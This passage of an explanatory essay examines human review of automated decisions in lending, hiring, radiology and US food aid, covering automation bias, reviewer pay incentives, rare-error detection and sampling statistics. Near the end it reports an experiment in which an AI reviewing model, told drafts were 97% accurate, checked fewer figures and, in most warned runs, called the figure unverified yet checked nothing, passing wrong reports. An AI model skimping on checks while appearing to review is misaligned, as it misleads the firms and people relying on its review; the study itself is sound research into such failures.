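About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from software that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from software that used both. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed its software's grades as readily as the second group followed those from the fair software.

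But neither group followed the software very closely. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use software's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either system every time.

The discriminatory advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair software and became a preference for men with the discriminatory software. The discriminatory software also led them to choose fewer Italians. Reviewers often overrode the software, but their overrides didn't remove its bias.

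Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by seven percentage points.

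The chance to adjust the estimates made the students more confident but their predictions less accurate, though the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant among students who adjusted the model's own estimates. The students were less likely to change an estimate that was far off than one that was slightly off, and when they did change a bad estimate, they tended to change it by less. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, concludes that they failed to act as an emergency brake against large errors. The students had little to go on besides a short profile, and a loan officer with bank statements has a much better chance of spotting a large mistake.

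People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested 528 people across 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. They chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

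Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links, for example, a racial group with high or low status. Taking the test made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job. Assuming the test takes ten minutes, it costs $7.66 per recruiter, or about 1.5 cents per decision over 500 decisions. But participants took it just before choosing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last that long.

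Participants had a four-minute limit, which would cost an employer 61 cents per résumé, so it is hard to tell whether they deferred to the AI or were rushing. The researchers had also matched the résumés for quality, so following the AI had no obvious disadvantage. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, professionals could lose money by choosing badly.

Experienced reviewers defer less to wrong automated suggestions, but they still make more errors because of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions had been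 right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them.

Some experiments may exaggerate the problem because participants have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of the studies it reviewed reported automation bias and four did not. All four used experts working in their own field, while many of the nine used online workers who were probably trying to finish quickly. The radiologists are an exception, since they were also experts doing a familiar task.

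A firm might reduce deference by having reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge simulated criminal cases and found that wrong AI advice affected them most when they saw it before making their own judgement. This order costs more because the reviewer has to work through every case instead of just looking for faults in an answer.

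### Reviewers who gain nothing by disagreeing

A reviewer can have good reason to accept an answer she knows may be wrong. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model her choice. Let *P* be her chance of being right if she works through the case, *Q* the software's chance of being right, *λ* the cost of the effort to her, *γ* her reward for a right decision and *β* her penalty for a wrong one. Working through the case pays her only if

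*P* − *Q* > *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

This is the break-even rule applied to the reviewer's own costs and rewards instead of everyone's. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, a loan officer who examines the file is right 98% of the time, and the effort costs her the equivalent of $3. She gains by examining the file only if more than $100 of her own money depends on getting the decision right. Few employers pay that way, so even a rational officer who doesn't defer to software would approve its output without examining the file.

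An employer can correct this by paying the reviewer extra for cases she works through and gets right. In the model, the smallest bonus that works is *λ*/*P*, or $3.06 here. That adds about 15% to the cost of a $20 review.

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. They could accept an AI's answer or work out their own. The researchers kept the maximum pay the same for everyone.

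| Pay | AI answers accepted without trying | Correct answers | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for any answer worked out correctly | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for answers worked out correctly when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus for every independent answer backfired. Many participants said they were working out the answer, then gave the AI's answer and collected the bonus. The bonus for difficult photographs worked better. On photographs that people usually identified better than the AI did, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and participants completed fewer photographs.

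Other bonuses have had less effect. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra 75 pence if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The offer was worth 7.5 pence on average and had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated answers with help from an AI that searched for evidence. They were right 72.4% of the time with a bonus for accuracy and 73.3% without one.

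There is only weak evidence that paying reviewers more for accuracy improves review. But the amounts were tiny, and none of the participants risked a bad appraisal or an angry manager. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals who took part. They saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override software and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. A firm could provide that guidance and feedback for much less than the cost of a bonus on every case.

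### When mistakes are rare

As software improves and its mistakes become rarer, reviewers can become more likely to miss each one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The students worked without software, but a loan officer who sees 19 correct refusals for every wrong one may similarly get into the habit of agreeing with the software.

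Hiring more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each reviewer independently catches 48.9% of the cancerous cells, a majority vote of three catches 48.4%, at three times the cost. In the students' results, too, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than one student did on average. Sending a case for further checks when any one of three reviewers objects would catch about 87% if their mistakes were independent, but it would also produce more false alarms.

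A cheaper remedy is to show reviewers more mistakes. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for rewards. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had got those right. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in these known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

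A lender could do something similar by slipping in files that it knows the software got wrong. One test file for every 20 real ones would add $1 to the cost of each $20 review. The lender would also learn what share of mistakes its officers miss, which it can't learn from the override rate. That share might be high, since doctors in the earlier messaging experiment missed most of the planted errors.

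### Fewer cases, more minutes

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

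A firm with a fixed budget can also spend more time on fewer cases. Suppose a lender has about $1,530 to review 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. Suppose also that 26-minute reviews correct 60% of the wrong refusals they cover, as in the first loan example, and that two-minute reviews correct 10%. Both percentages are invented, and the results in the table are calculated from them.

| How the lender spends about $1,530 | Refusals reviewed | Mistakes among them | Mistakes corrected |
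|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every refusal | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 26 minutes on a random sample | 77 | 4 | 2 |
| 26 minutes on selected refusals, 30% of them wrong | 77 | 23 | 14 |

Careful review of a random sample corrects fewer mistakes than a hasty look at everything, unless the lender uses what it finds to fix the software. Careful review of selected refusals corrects almost three times as many. In this example, selection corrects more mistakes than the hasty look if more than about 11% of the selected refusals are wrong, roughly twice the overall rate. Selection may also make reviewers less likely to miss mistakes, because they see them more often.

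The lender therefore needs a better way to choose cases for review than the banks' traffic-light system, which sends analysts only those the software rates as uncertain.

### A simulation of food-aid checks

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated selective review for SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. From October 2027, a state that makes payment errors worth 6% or more of its benefits will have to fund at least 5% of those benefits itself, so states have a strong reason to check cases before they pay.

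In SNAP, a caseworker makes the first decision, and the software only chooses which cases a second, experienced employee should check. The simulation therefore isn't about human review of automated decisions, but a lender or insurer could choose cases for review in the same way.

The simulation compares three methods:

- A statistical model ranks households by their risk of an error, and the reviewer searches one or more parts of each file, such as income or rent.
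- An AI reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.
- The reviewer checks the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest households, then searches risky files without flags.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and searching one part of a file takes ten. At an assumed labor cost of $40 an hour, including benefits, each check costs $3.33 and each search costs $6.67. The federal government would reimburse a quarter of these costs.

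In the simulation, 27 of the 49 jurisdictions (48 states and the District of Columbia) began at or above the 6% limit. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where risk scores alone and the combined method both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. For almost every state, the reviews cost far less than the smallest penalty they would avoid.

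Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags point to a real error and that reviewers correct 80% of those errors, so each corrected error costs $5.21 ($3.33 ÷ 0.64). A search succeeds only half the time, so it would cost $13.33 per success even if every part of a file the reviewer searched contained an error. A successful search can correct several errors at once, which narrows the gap a little. The combined method was still cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the times and success rates.

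Nobody has yet shown that an AI can find these errors so reliably in real case files. It also can't flag a job that the applicant never mentioned, which is why AI flags alone failed in Massachusetts. The costs exclude building the system and correcting the errors that reviewers find. The five-minute assumption is plausible, since experienced caseworkers in one state took less time than that to check a household's income.

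A more serious limit is that the data cover only households that received benefits. They leave out people whom the state wrongly refused, and the harm from waiting longer for food aid. If one flag in five is false, some families will have to find extra documents for no reason. The new penalty is based on payments that are too low as well as too high, but not on wrongful refusals, so a state has less reason to look for those.

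### How many clean checks justify stopping?

A firm whose reviewers keep finding no errors will want to stop paying them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how many checks in a row must find no errors before the firm can stop. Let *q* be the error rate below which review isn't worth its cost. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *k* random checks would be (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *q* once that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/*q* checks.

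In Lijo's main example, a missed error takes ten hours to put right, and review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85%. The firm then needs 352 checks in a row without a mistake. The number of checks depends heavily on how long an error takes to put right. All the results in the next table are calculated, assuming that the reviewer catches every error.

| Decision | Cost per review | Loss from an error | Error rate at which review stops paying | Clean checks needed | Cost of those checks |
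|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | $20 | $1,000 | 2% | 149 | $2,980 |
| Blood-thinner renewal that puts a patient in hospital | $13.42 | $50,000 (invented) | 0.027% | About 11,200 | $150,000 |

The lender can afford its 149 checks but might not pass them. Even if only 1% of its refusals are wrong, half the 2% limit, it has just a 22% chance of finding no mistakes. If it finds one, it needs about 237 checks in total, with no further mistakes, to be as confident that it is within the limit. Doctronic can switch to checking only a sample of renewals after 1,250 have been checked. Even if none of those caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.24%, nine times the limit in the table.

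A firm can also pass because its reviewers miss mistakes. If they miss half of them, 149 checks that find no mistakes show only that the error rate is below about 4%. The firm has to test its reviewers with known mistakes before it can trust a clean record. It also has to restart the count of checks when it changes the software or begins to serve different customers.

Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts a drafter too much, using AI models rather than people as reviewers. The reviewing model checked short financial reports that another model had supposedly drafted, and it could look up each report's nine figures in company filings. Lijo had put a wrong figure into 30% of the drafts. When told the true error rate, the reviewing model let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per report, and 22.5% of the reports went out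 with a mistake.

Warning the model to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. People might behave differently, but a firm that tells its reviewers the software is 97% accurate should at least have measured the accuracy itself.

### The applicant outside the sample

Reviewing a sample of decisions can lower a firm's average error rate without helping a particular person. If a lender reviews one refusal in a hundred, the other 99 applicants get no human check. Even if the lender's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, a woman whose second salary the software missed may still be wrongly refused. Article 22 of the GDPR and California's appeal option both give rights to individual applicants.

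Firms can reply that appeals fill this gap. In the first loan example, sampling and appeals together cost 48 cents per decision (8 + 40 cents), compared with $8 for reviewing every refusal in advance. Sampling can reveal faults that nobody complains about, and appeals let each applicant contest her own result.

Appeals can correct errors only in the cases people appeal, and few people may appeal, as with denied claims in HealthCare.gov plans. Reviewers may also defer to the software's refusal if they see it before judging the case themselves.

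A firm can do more for people who never appeal by reopening old cases when the sample reveals a fault. Suppose the lender finds the missing-salary problem in one of four sampled refusals. It can then search the other 396 for a second regular payment. If it finds 20 files with one, reviewing them costs $400, and the applicants get a correction without having to discover the mistake themselves. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends monitoring results continuously, because checks by individual reviewers didn't prevent discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

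Correcting a decision after it takes effect is too late for some people. A refused borrower may still want the loan a month later, but a patient whose insurer wrongly stops paying for a nursing home may have had to leave by then. When waiting does lasting harm, a firm has to review every such decision before it takes effect, rather than only a sample.
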